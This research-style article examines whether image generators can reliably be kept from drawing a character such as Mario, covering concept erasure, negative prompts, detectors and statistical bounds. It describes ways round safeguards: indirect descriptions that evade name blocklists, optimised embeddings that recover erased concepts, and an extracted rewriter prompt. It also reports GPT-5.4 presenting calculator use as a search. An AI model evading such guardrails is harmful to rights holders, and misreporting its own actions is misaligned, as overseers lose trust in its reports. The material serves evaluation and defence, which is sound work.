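# Can a generative model be made to reliably never produce a narrow class of outputs?

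## What would it mean for a model never to draw a given character?

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL·E or Google's Imagen, is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, many of them gathered from the public web, and fictional characters appear often in those collections. The models can therefore draw Mario, the moustached plumber of Nintendo's video games, in scenes that no artist ever made. Rights holders have sued over generated pictures, and commercial providers now block some requests for such pictures, but inconsistently. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen widely used models in March 2026 and found that all of them readily produced recognisable characters, celebrities or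 logos.

Suppose a provider wants its model never to draw a target character, such as Mario. The provider presumably still wants the model to draw everything else, including plumbers, moustaches, red caps and video games. A model that refused every request would never draw Mario, but it would be useless. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore scored both requirements in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, a study of fifty characters. They checked whether the character appears in the picture and whether the picture still contains the general thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse when the user asked for Mickey Mouse. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. Whether a model can meet both, and how anyone would check, depends on how the picture is generated.

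### From prompt to picture

Most research on this problem uses latent diffusion models, the design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* and that Stable Diffusion follows. Training begins with an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent *z*. The training program adds random noise *ε* to the latent, a little or a lot depending on a randomly chosen time step *t*, and passes the noisy latent to a second network. That network also receives the caption, which a text encoder has turned into a list of numbers, the text embedding *c*. Its only task is to predict the noise. The training loss is

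$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

where *ε*θ is the network, *θ* its weights and *z*t the noisy latent. In words, the loss is the squared error of the network's guess, averaged over images, captions, noise and time steps. Training adjusts the weights to make it small.

Generation works in reverse. The text encoder converts the user's prompt into a text embedding, and the sampler, the procedure that operates the network, starts from a latent of pure random noise. The network predicts the noise and the sampler removes a portion of it. These two steps are repeated on the slightly cleaner result, often about fifty times. At every step, the text embedding steers the prediction through cross-attention layers, which link regions of the latent to parts of the prompt. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels. Because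 the starting noise differs from run to run, one prompt can give many different pictures, so it is more accurate to say how likely a prompt is to produce Mario than whether it does.

The program never looks Mario up when it draws him. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a record from a database. A developer can remove a particular image from the training set and train again, but "Mario" is a pattern the model learned from many images, and no one can identify the weights that encode only that pattern.

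One more piece of machinery matters here, because several defences work through it. Samplers strengthen the effect of the prompt by a method called classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. (Its predecessor needed a separately trained image classifier, hence the name.) During training the program sometimes replaces the caption with an empty one, ∅, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without a description. During sampling it makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

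$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

The guidance scale *s* sets the strength. At *s* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Hoag and colleagues ran their open models at 7.5. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) lists GLIDE, DALL-E 2, Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted the method. The method also applies to flow matching, a newer family in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise, and *VSF* (2025) gives the corresponding formulas.

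A negative prompt, text that the sampler steers the image away from, enters by a single substitution. The embedding *n* of the unwanted text takes the place of the empty caption:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,n)\big]$$

With "Mario" as the negative prompt and *s* at 7.5, the prediction for Mario has a weight of −6.5, so each step pushes away from him. The method takes little compute and doesn't change the model's weights, but it is weakest against the requests closest to the target, as Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*. The distance between the final prediction and the prediction for Mario equals *s* times the difference between the network's predictions for the user's prompt and the negative prompt. If that difference shrinks, so does the distance.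 A user who asks for exactly "Mario" gets the model's plain prediction for "Mario", with no push away from him at all. A prompt with different wording also weakens the push if it leads the network to a similar prediction. Jain and colleagues measured consistently smaller differences for adversarial prompts than for harmless ones at every stage of denoising.

### Where a developer can intervene

Negative prompting acts on the sampling procedure, which is one of four places where a developer can try to exclude a character. The first is the training data. Before training, the developer can leave out pictures of Mario or remove his name from the captions. The second is the weights of the trained model. Researchers change these by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data, or by what *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and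 Qi, 2025) calls closed-form editing, which calculates new values for some weights directly. The third is sampling, where the developer can alter the guidance or the text embedding. Changing a trained model or its sampling to stop it from producing the target is usually called concept erasure. The fourth place is outside the model. Guardrails, the checks and changes around a deployed model, include blocklists of names, language models that rewrite the user's prompt, and classifiers that inspect the finished picture.

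Control over these places depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers controls all four. If it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can use a different sampler and leave the guardrails off. Only the developer's choices about data and weights remain in the downloaded model, and users can change the weights too. The three open-weight models in the test by Hoag and colleagues refused none of 1,809 prompts.

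Guardrails also raise the question of whether "never" applies to what a service delivers or to what it contains. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter able to catch Spider-Man has most likely learned from pictures of Spider-Man. A service might therefore never deliver the character while still containing a good deal of information about him. That may be fine for a provider worried about what reaches its customers, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the information gone.

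### A ladder of tests

The claim that a model never draws Mario means little unless it specifies what a tester may do to the model. Kim and Qi define the aim of concept erasure as ensuring that prompts that include the target don't produce images that represent it. This definition doesn't cover prompts that produce Mario without naming him, or testers who do more than write prompts. The tests in the literature can be roughly ordered by how much of the system the tester controls.

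| Test | What the tester controls | Who is in that position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | Plain prompts, with or without the name | Any user |
| Paraphrase | Rewordings, misspellings, descriptions of the target | Any user with some patience |
| Optimised prompts | Text that a search program has found, often unreadable | A user with many attempts, or with a similar model at home |
| Embeddings and latents | The numbers that the text encoder or the sampler would normally supply | Anyone who runs the model |
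| Changes to the weights | The model itself | Anyone who has the weights and can train |

The two lowest rungs include people who mean no harm. Hoag and colleagues separate inadvertent generation, in which a user gets a protected character without wanting one, from deliberate attempts to obtain one. On the higher rungs, everyone is trying to obtain the character. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually explicit account of such an attacker, who can read the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, has example pictures from an image search and has moderate computing power. Knowing the method makes the attack adaptive, meaning that it is designed to defeat that particular defence. Pham and colleagues don't let the attacker change the weights, because fine-tuning on enough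 pictures of the target would trivially bring it back.

Pham and colleagues' attack, concept inversion, learns a new input embedding that makes the erased model draw the target again. Its success would reveal nothing about what the erased model retained if a freely chosen embedding could make a model draw anything. To check this, they tried the underlying technique on subjects that were probably missing from the training data. They also trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of one model's data. The technique worked significantly worse on what a model had not been trained on. The same concern is stronger at the top rung, because enough training can teach a model a character that was never in its original data. The useful measure there is probably how much training an erased model needs to draw the target, compared with a model that never had the target in its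 data.

Kim and Qi call access to the model's internals rare in the real world. That is fair for hosted services but wrong for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tests that use this access are worth running even for a hosted service, because two quite different models can respond alike to ordinary prompts. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that avoids the target when a prompt calls for it from one that has lost the ability to draw it. Either model, asked for Mario, would produce a decent picture of something else. Pham and colleagues suspected that the erasure methods of 2023 mostly did the former, acting as a kind of input filter, and that tests limited to mild variations of the original prompts had hidden this.

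### Average and worst case

Numbers from the lower rungs are averages. Let *p*(*y*) be the chance that input *y* produces a picture of the target, *D* the spread of requests that users or a benchmark send, and *R* the set of inputs open to a given tester. Then

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}\,[\,p(y)\,], \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{y\in R}\, p(y)$$

The average can be tiny while the worst case is close to one if the bad inputs are rare in *D*. An attacker searches for bad inputs instead of drawing from *D*, and once he finds one that works, he can use it every time or post it for others.

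Lu and colleagues measured the distance between the two on ten kinds of object and three art styles. One method they tested, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), recalculates some of the cross-attention weights. A classifier still found the erased target in 4.4% of the edited model's pictures with ordinary prompts, 26.8% with prompts from an automated search, and 71.2% with an optimised embedding. When the original model carried out the first five of fifty denoising steps and the edited model continued from the partly denoised latent, the target appeared in 42.7% of cases. This last test is more a diagnosis than an attack, because someone who has the original model hardly needs the edited one. Even with ordinary prompts, if each picture carried an independent 4.4% chance, a user who asked twenty times would have a 59% chance of seeing the target at least once.

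Another method, STEREO, searches for adversarial prompts during erasure and trains against them. It held up much better, at 0.0% with ordinary prompts and 6.3% with an optimised embedding. But it was worse at drawing unrelated subjects, which is an example of the plumber problem. The classifier recognised those subjects in 52.8% of STEREO's pictures, against 75.0% for UCE.

In the same results, a third model, which the researchers had trained directly to do badly on the target, produced it in 0.6% of pictures under an optimised embedding but in 6.5% under optimised prompts. The model turns every prompt into an embedding, so a tester with full control of the embeddings can do anything that a tester who writes prompts can, and the true worst case for embeddings must be at least as high. The embedding search must therefore have missed embeddings that produce the target more often. Even when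 an attack fails, the measured rate is only a lower bound on the worst case.

### Why characters make a good test, and where they mislead

Mario is harmless, and almost anyone can tell whether he is in a picture, but he is hard to exclude. He et al. note that a character behaves like a general concept, appearing in many poses, sizes and variations, so methods built to catch near-copies of a training image are a poor fit. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) likewise observes that a model can reconstruct a protected character without reproducing any particular picture it was trained on. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this the Snoopy problem. It is difficult to get the image generator Midjourney to reproduce one specific Dalí painting but easy to get Snoopy or Mickey Mouse, because a model learns their consistent, distinctive traits from many examples.

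Those traits can also evoke a character whose name never appears in the prompt, so prohibiting a name is different from prohibiting the character. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a request for an adventurous archaeologist with a whip and a fedora produced a figure who looked like Indiana Jones, and a request for a "well-known plumber" produced Mario.

Bogen and colleagues ask whether a ban on Spider-Man extends to photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and warn that broad suppression would also catch parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. The answer depends partly on the service. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, includes separate policies for a stock-photo library, a parody-friendly creative assistant and a fan-convention site, and it allows for exemptions, so a recognisable Mario may be allowed under some policies and blocked under others.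 A developer has to define which images are banned before anyone can count violations. Doing this for characters is good practice for harder cases, where the boundary is no clearer and the similar outputs that a ban might catch matter more.

The comparison with dangerous outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon, is imperfect because a character is defined by its looks, while an answer is harmful because of its use. One can tell whether a picture shows Mario by looking at it. Who asked for the picture and what they will do with it may affect whether it is lawful, but not whether it shows Mario. The same paragraph of chemistry, however, may serve a student or a poisoner, and several answers that are each innocent on their own may together provide something that no filter would have allowed in a single answer. Bogen and colleagues make the general point that controlling a model's outputs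 does not control what people do with them, since that would require foreseeing behaviour in an unlimited number of contexts.

The stakes also differ, because a provider could reasonably tolerate one stray Mario in a million pictures, while even one complete set of weapon instructions might be unacceptable. If developers cannot reliably keep out a character that any child can recognise, that is a bad sign for targets that experts argue about. Success with Mario would be much weaker evidence that developers can keep out those harder targets, because it would leave open whether anyone can tell from the output alone what the model was supposed to withhold.

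## How is success measured, and how much testing would support "never"?

He and colleagues turned their two requirements, leaving out the character and still drawing what the user wanted, into two scores called DETECT and CONS. DETECT is the number of characters, out of fifty, that a detector recognises:

$$\mathrm{DETECT}=\sum_{C\in\mathcal{D}} d(C, I_C)$$

Here *D* is the list of characters, *I*C is the picture the model generated when prompted for character *C*, and *d* is 1 if the detector finds the character in it and 0 otherwise. A lower score is better.

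CONS, short for consistency, measures the second requirement. For each character, GPT-4 named the general thing a user would want (a cartoon mouse for Mickey), and the researchers checked its answers. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, estimated the probability that the picture shows that thing. CONS is the average of these probabilities over the fifty characters.

A small experiment shows why both scores are necessary. When He and colleagues gave the open image model Playground v2.5 the characters' names, DETECT was 33 and CONS was 0.74. When they replaced three letters of each name at random, DETECT fell to 1, which alone would suggest almost perfect protection. But CONS also fell, to 0.33, because the model mostly no longer drew what the user wanted, such as a mouse or a plumber.

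CONS is a rough measure. If people judged that one picture shows the general thing and another does not, CONS scores the first higher about 82% of the time. It also covers only requests for the fifty characters, so it would miss damage to unrelated subjects, such as Lu and colleagues found in STEREO.

Commercial services can also refuse a prompt, so Hoag and colleagues used two different measures. The refusal rate is the share of prompts for which the service returns no picture. The occurrence rate is the share that yield a picture with a recognisable target. Both are shares of all prompts, so refusals keep the occurrence rate down. A service that refuses half of all prompts and draws the target in a third of the rest has an occurrence rate of 17%, and these are roughly the figures for Amazon's Titan Image G2.

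Neither rate measures how often a service refuses harmless requests, because every prompt in the benchmark names or describes a protected character, celebrity or logo.

### How good are the judges?

Both teams used vision-language models as detectors because there were tens of thousands of pictures, too many to inspect by hand. He and colleagues chose GPT-4V after six of them had independently labelled 200 pictures. It matched their majority verdict 82.5% of the time, and 80% on another fifty characters. It was most accurate when asked whether the picture contained any copyrighted character. When the question named the suspected character, accuracy fell to 69%, perhaps because the question was leading.

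Accuracy alone doesn't reveal which way a detector errs. Recall is the share of pictures with the target that the detector flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything, at the expense of precision. The F1 score combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

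Hoag and colleagues compared fourteen detectors on 14,809 pictures, of which 6,885 contained the target. The best had an F1 of 71.3% and an accuracy of 67.7%. Those figures imply that it had a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 61%, and that it flagged nearly half of the pictures without the target. A detector that flagged every picture would have an F1 of 63%.

This probably makes the detector look worse than it is. The pictures without the target came from searches for it or attempts to generate it, so many were presumably near misses. The human labels also recorded whether one particular character, celebrity or logo was present, while the detector looked for any character, celebrity or logo, so some of its apparent false alarms may have been correct. In the main test, the same detector flagged only 1% to 4% of the pictures that the open model FLUX.1-dev generated from descriptions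 of celebrities, so its false-positive rate on those pictures can hardly have been higher. A detector's error rates depend heavily on the pictures it is given, so a developer would need to measure those rates again on the output of the model under test.

Even a perfect detector would not establish whether an image infringes copyright. He and colleagues asked whether a character is similar enough to be recognised, which they treat as closely related to infringement but not equivalent to it. In *AMCR*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that, under the legal test, a generated image infringes if it results from exposure to a protected work and is substantially similar to that work. Recognition and infringement can each occur without the other. The gloveless Mickey Mouse of *Steamboat Willie* is recognisable, but his American copyright has expired. A close copy of an obscure character might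 infringe even if the detector cannot recognise it because the original was not in its training data.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose for the moment that the detector is perfect, and that a tester generates *n* independent pictures without seeing Mario once. If the model's true rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

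$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety tests of AI models.

| Clean pictures | 95% upper bound on the rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
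| 3 | 63% | Pictures per character for each countermeasure in He and colleagues |
| 18 | 15% | Pictures per character, celebrity or logo in Hoag and colleagues |
| 520 | 0.57% | AdvBench, a common set of harmful prompts, in Kaur |
| 3,618 | 0.083% | All pictures per model in Hoag and colleagues |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | |

Hoag and colleagues gave fourteen models 1,809 prompts each and asked for two pictures per prompt, or 3,618 pictures per model. None of the models came close to avoiding the target entirely. Even if one had produced no target pictures, its true rate could still have been as high as 0.083%. A model that draws the target once in 10,000 pictures would produce none in this test about 70% of the time.

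The 3,618 pictures are also spread over 201 characters, celebrities and logos, so a claim about Mario alone would rest on 18 pictures. Even if none of those 18 showed Mario, the true rate could still be 15%. The benchmarks were designed to rank models that fail often, and they do that well, but they are far too small to support "never" for any single character.

The pictures are also not independent, since prompts about the same character tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction, which Kaur recommends reporting, divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures in a cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With clusters of 18 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 3,618 pictures count as about 1,340 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.22%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, but it always raises the bound.

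If the detector catches only 80% of Marios, a run of *n* pictures without flags limits the rate of *detected* Marios to 3/*n*, so the bound on the true rate is 3/(0.8*n*). For 3,618 pictures, this raises the bound only slightly, from 0.083% to about 0.10%. False positives are a bigger problem. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of pictures would raise about 36 flags on 3,618 pictures that contain no Mario. Counting every flag as a Mario would give a rate of 1%, twelve times the 0.083% bound from a run without flags.

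A person can look through 36 pictures in a few minutes, but not three billion. A large company could generate that many. Playground v2.5 took 5.1 seconds per picture on He and colleagues' two graphics cards, so one such pair would need about 485 years and ten thousand pairs less than three weeks. The same 1% error rate would produce 30 million flags. Someone would have to judge them all correctly, and even He and colleagues' six annotators did not always agree about what they saw. In a test for a rate below one in a billion, the result would probably depend on how the tester classifies a few ambiguous pictures.

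### Whose prompts?

All of these bounds apply only to the mixture of prompts that the tester sampled. Kaur states formally that a clean result on one distribution of prompts places no upper bound on the failure rate under another, unless some assumption links the two distributions. The model might fail only on a kind of prompt that is very rare in the test and very common in use.

The extreme case is an adversary, who searches for the worst prompt instead of sampling at random. A model with an average rate of 0.083% could draw Mario every time for one prompt in 1,200 and never for the others. More random sampling lowers the bound on the average, but the worst-case rate is still 100% if one such prompt exists.

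Failed attacks are better evidence here, and Kaur offers a way to weigh them. Let *q*₁ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against a model that can still produce the target, and *q*₀ the chance that it appears to succeed against one that can't. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model can still produce the target by (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.1, one failure divides those odds by nine. If *q*₀ is instead 0.85, five independent failures together divide them by less than eight. These values are illustrative, but they show why an attack success rate means little until someone has also tried the attack on a model that never learned the target, as Pham and colleagues did with their handwritten digits.

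This is demanding because a campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it contains, since the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last. The tester also has to estimate *q*₁ from a positive control, a model known to have the ability. For Mario, the control could be an erased model from which other researchers have already recovered him. Even then, the calculation covers only the kind of attack that the tester tried, and a later attack may work differently.

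### Forecasting from small tests

For ordinary use, a developer might hope to predict rare failures without generating billions of outputs. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this for text. A prompt that produced a refusal once may produce something else on the hundredth try, so they measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the share of sampled outputs that show the unwanted behaviour (*p*(*y*) in the worst-case formula above). They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

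The method turns each elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,\psi_n + b$$

where *ψ*n is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, extend the line to a larger *n*, and convert the score back into a probability. That gives a forecast for the worst prompt among, say, 90,000 when they have tested only 900.

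At that distance, 86% of their forecasts about requests for dangerous chemical and biological information fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that accurate, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A developer could use such forecasts as a warning of a coming failure, but they are a poor basis for certifying that none will occur.

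The experiments extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. The forecasts use only ten data points, so they depend on which prompts happened to be in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment will be of the same kinds as those in the test, and that adversaries do not adapt to the model.

The method would be harder to apply to Mario. Most of the experiments used the probability of one particular text, which a language model provides directly. An image model doesn't provide the probability that Mario appears somewhere in a picture, so a tester would have to generate many pictures for each prompt and count how many show him. If erasure worked well enough that every count was zero, the tester would have no line to fit. The method is therefore most useful for models that already fail occasionally.

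Other rare-event methods need fewer samples, but their estimates still depend on the choice of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, split a tiny probability into a product of larger ones. They find prompts that make a model's behaviour somewhat extreme, search near those for more extreme cases, and repeat. This took as few as 200 evaluations for behaviours such as producing very long responses. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

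The most direct way to get realistic prompts is to reuse real ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed past ChatGPT conversations with a new model and later compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates observed after release. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for its habit of using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI says the lowest failure rate the method can measure is about one in 200,000 messages. An image service could presumably replay its users' old requests to get a fair estimate of how often its customers will see Mario by accident, with a similar lower limit.

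## Does blocking a character's name stop its picture?

An image service trying to avoid generating pictures of Mario will usually start by blocking his name. A blocklist, the simplest guardrail, compares each prompt with a list of names and refuses any that match. In 2024, OpenAI's DALL·E 3 answered requests for Mario or Batman with a message about its content policy, but He et al. got it to produce pictures of both by describing the characters without naming them.

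An indirect description is a prompt that evokes a character by its features without naming it. Luxi He and colleagues call this technique indirect anchoring. Just two generic keywords, "videogame" and "plumber", consistently produced Mario, though a user who typed them might not have had him in mind.

### Finding the words

He and colleagues searched for effective indirect descriptions of their fifty characters. First, GPT-4 wrote candidates for each character. Some were single keywords and others were descriptions of about 60 words, near the limit of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Then the researchers ranked the candidates by how likely they seemed to produce the character.

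One ranking used the image model's own text encoder. If *g*(*C*) is the embedding of the character's name and *g*(*w*) the embedding of a candidate, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s_w=\frac{g(C)\cdot g(w)}{\lVert g(C)\rVert\,\lVert g(w)\rVert}$$

A score near 1 means that the encoder turns the candidate and the name into similar lists of numbers, so He and colleagues expected such candidates to steer the picture toward the character.

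Another ranking, for keywords only, was based on the kind of data such models learn from and did not use the model itself. The researchers counted how often each keyword and the character's name occur together in the captions of LAION-2B, a very large collection of captioned web images, and in three text-only collections. As a baseline, they also took keywords in the order a language model produced them.

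Most of the tests used Playground v2.5. When the prompt contained the name, the model drew about 60% of the fifty characters. With a 60-word description and no name, it drew about 48%. Five keywords from the LAION ranking produced almost as many characters as a full description, and twenty produced more. Keywords from LAION mostly worked better than those from the text-only collections, probably because image models train on captions like LAION's.

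Descriptions closer to a character's name produced more of the characters. He et al. generated 100 descriptions of each character and compared the one closest to the name, by the cosine score, with the one farthest from it. The closest descriptions produced 24 characters and the farthest produced 16. The names themselves produced about 30, so a user facing a perfect name filter could still have got about four-fifths as many characters with the closest descriptions, and about half as many with the farthest.

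Misspelled names were a smaller problem for blocklists, at least in 2024, since the open models rarely drew the character from them.

### Rewriting the prompt

A service can have a language model rewrite the prompt instead of refusing it, as DALL·E 3 did. To simulate this, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 the DALL·E rewriter's instructions, which people had extracted from the product, and sent the rewritten prompts to Playground v2.5. The number of characters detected fell from 30.3 to 14.3 out of fifty, averaged over three runs. CONS, which measures whether the image still shows the general thing the user wanted, rose slightly from 0.75 to 0.80, probably because the rewritten prompts contained more detail.

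The rewritten prompt for "Mario" shows why 14 characters still appeared. The rewriter removed the name but described him indirectly, as a middle-aged man of Italian descent from the world of classic video games, with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. Across the rewritten prompts, He and colleagues found the same pattern. Those that failed contained on average 0.67 of the character's top five LAION keywords, against 0.39 for those that worked. The rewriter has to keep what the user wants and drop what identifies the character, and for a character like Mario these are largely the same features.

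The researchers then added negative prompts, which steer the sampler away from what they describe. The table shows how many characters out of fifty were detected when the model received the character's name and when it received the rewritten prompt.

| Negative prompt | Prompt is the name | Prompt is rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| "Copyrighted character" | 30.3 | 17.3 |
| The character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
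| The name, five embedding-ranked keywords and five LAION keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Using "copyrighted character" as the negative prompt had no useful effect, because copyrighted characters have no common look for the sampler to steer away from. The character's own name worked much better, but mainly after the rewriter had changed the prompt, when it nearly halved the number of characters. This fits the guidance formula, which gives no push away from Mario when the prompt and the negative prompt are the same. The drop from 30.3 to 23.7 in that case probably happened because guidance no longer strengthened the prompt as it usually does.

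The full combination also worked on other models. The count fell from 33.0 to 1.7 on Stable Diffusion XL, from 33.7 to 2.0 on DeepFloyd IF and from 24.7 to 4.7 on PixArt-α, and CONS did not fall on any of them. It worked less well on VideoFusion, a video model, which still produced 11.3 characters, down from 28.3.

These results depend on the large assumption that a service can tell which character a prompt will produce, so that it can put the character's name in the negative prompt. This is trivial when the user's prompt names Mario, but hard when it doesn't. He et al. sketch two ways to identify the character. When they supplied the correct name as a negative prompt against paragraph-length descriptions, the number of detected characters fell by more than half. A real service would do worse whenever it failed to identify the character, and it would have no name to supply for a character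 it had never listed.

No one in this experiment tried to get around the defence. The 4.3 characters that remained came from plain requests, with one picture per character in each run. A user who got a picture that was almost Mario could adjust the prompt and try again.

### Telling the model to be original

A newer approach surrounds the user's request with instructions to avoid copying. Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, tested two versions on the same fifty characters. The "chain-of-thought" version asks the model, step by step, to imagine a novel interpretation, add a creative twist, and then check that the result is legally distinct. The "task instruction" version asks for an original creation with inventive shapes, different colours and fantastical clothing.

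Both techniques come from work on language models, which can follow steps and check their answers. The image models in this test turn the whole instruction into a text embedding and use it to guide denoising, so they don't carry out the check. If the instructions help, it is probably because some of their words describe a different-looking picture. Sarna and colleagues suspect that this is why the task instruction, which mentions clothing and colours, sometimes did much better than the list of steps.

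Human judges decided whether each picture infringed, which in practice seems to have meant whether it resembled the original too closely. The table gives the share of the fifty characters for which the judges said yes. "Keywords" means the researchers replaced the name with ten features of the character, their simple version of prompt rewriting.

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 3 | PixArt |
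|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 68% | 78% | 66% |
| Name, with task instruction | 6% | 72% | 60% |
| Keywords | 12% | 38% | 32% |
| Name, with negative prompt | 12% | 16% | 44% |
| Name, with negative prompt and task instruction | 0% | 8% | 18% |
| Keywords, with negative prompt | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Keywords, with negative prompt and task instruction | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The fall from 68% to 6% on Stable Diffusion 2 did not carry over to the other two models. On Stable Diffusion 3, the same instruction removed only three of the fifty characters, and the chain-of-thought version added one. Sarna and colleagues suggest that larger models may have memorised the characters more thoroughly. They also chose the wording from five candidates by comparing results on Stable Diffusion 2, which gave the instruction an advantage on that model and could also explain the difference.

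Sarna and colleagues found negative prompts far more effective on Stable Diffusion 3 than He and colleagues did on Playground v2.5, even when the prompt contained the name. Differences in setup may explain part of this. Sarna and colleagues used a guidance scale of 7.5, while He and colleagues used 3, and they put the name inside a longer sentence, so the prompt and the negative prompt were no longer identical. A developer can't assume that a negative prompt that works on one model, at one setting, will work as well on another.

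Some of the protection left users with a worse picture. For certain characters, negative prompting on Stable Diffusion 3 produced only an empty background. On Stable Diffusion 2, adding a negative prompt to the name lowered the relevance score, which compares the picture with the character's keywords, by about 15%. But this score is a poor measure of what users lose, because a picture that successfully avoids the character ought to match fewer of its keywords. Astro Boy's, for example, include pointy hair, red boots and jet-powered boots. CONS avoids this problem because it checks only for the general thing.

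An instruction to change the costume will do little to disguise a character whom people recognise by his shape. Pikachu was still recognisable after the instruction had changed his clothing and some of his colours. PixArt still produced Groot, the walking tree from Marvel's films, when a negative prompt and a task instruction were used together.

### What the services refused in March 2026

In the experiments above, researchers imitated a company's defences on open models. Hoag and colleagues tested companies' actual defences through the interfaces they sell to developers, along with three open models for comparison. A third of the 1,809 prompts contained the target's name, either alone or followed by a description of its appearance. For the rest, Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, wrote either indirect descriptions of about 30 or 60 words or lists of up to fifty keywords.

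| Model | Refusal rate | Occurrence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Titan Image G2 | 50% | 17% |
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 37% | 14% |
| Runway Gen-4 Image | 31% | 19% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 16% | 40% |
| OpenAI DALL·E 3 | 11% | 18% |
| Google Nano Banana | 11% | 45% |
| Google Imagen 3 | 6% | 44% |
| Google Imagen 4 | 5% | 49% |
| Three hosted Stability AI models | about 1% each | 38–42% |
| Three open models | 0% | 34–44% |

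The two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80% of the prompts that contained a name. Most of the named prompts they let through were for company logos. They refused close to 100% of the prompts that named characters and celebrities, and adding a description after the name did not help a prompt get through. So a service can block these names almost completely.

On average, the fourteen models refused 7–8% of indirect descriptions and produced a recognisable target for 27–28%. Prompts that named the target produced a recognisable one about half the time, but that average includes many models that hardly refused anything.

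The overall figure for indirect descriptions mixes characters with celebrities, who appeared in only 7–8% of cases. For characters alone, the occurrence rates depended on the kind of character:

| Kind of character | Occurrence rate with indirect descriptions, average of fourteen models |
|---|---|
| Comic superheroes and villains | 47–48% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 27% |
| Video game characters | 27–28% |

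Gen-4 Image is the clearest example of how little a name block can do. It refused nearly every request that named a superhero. When the prompt instead described the superhero in 60 words, it refused 18% of the time and produced a recognisable picture of the character 43% of the time. The open model FLUX.1-dev produced a recognisable picture 59% of the time on the same prompts.

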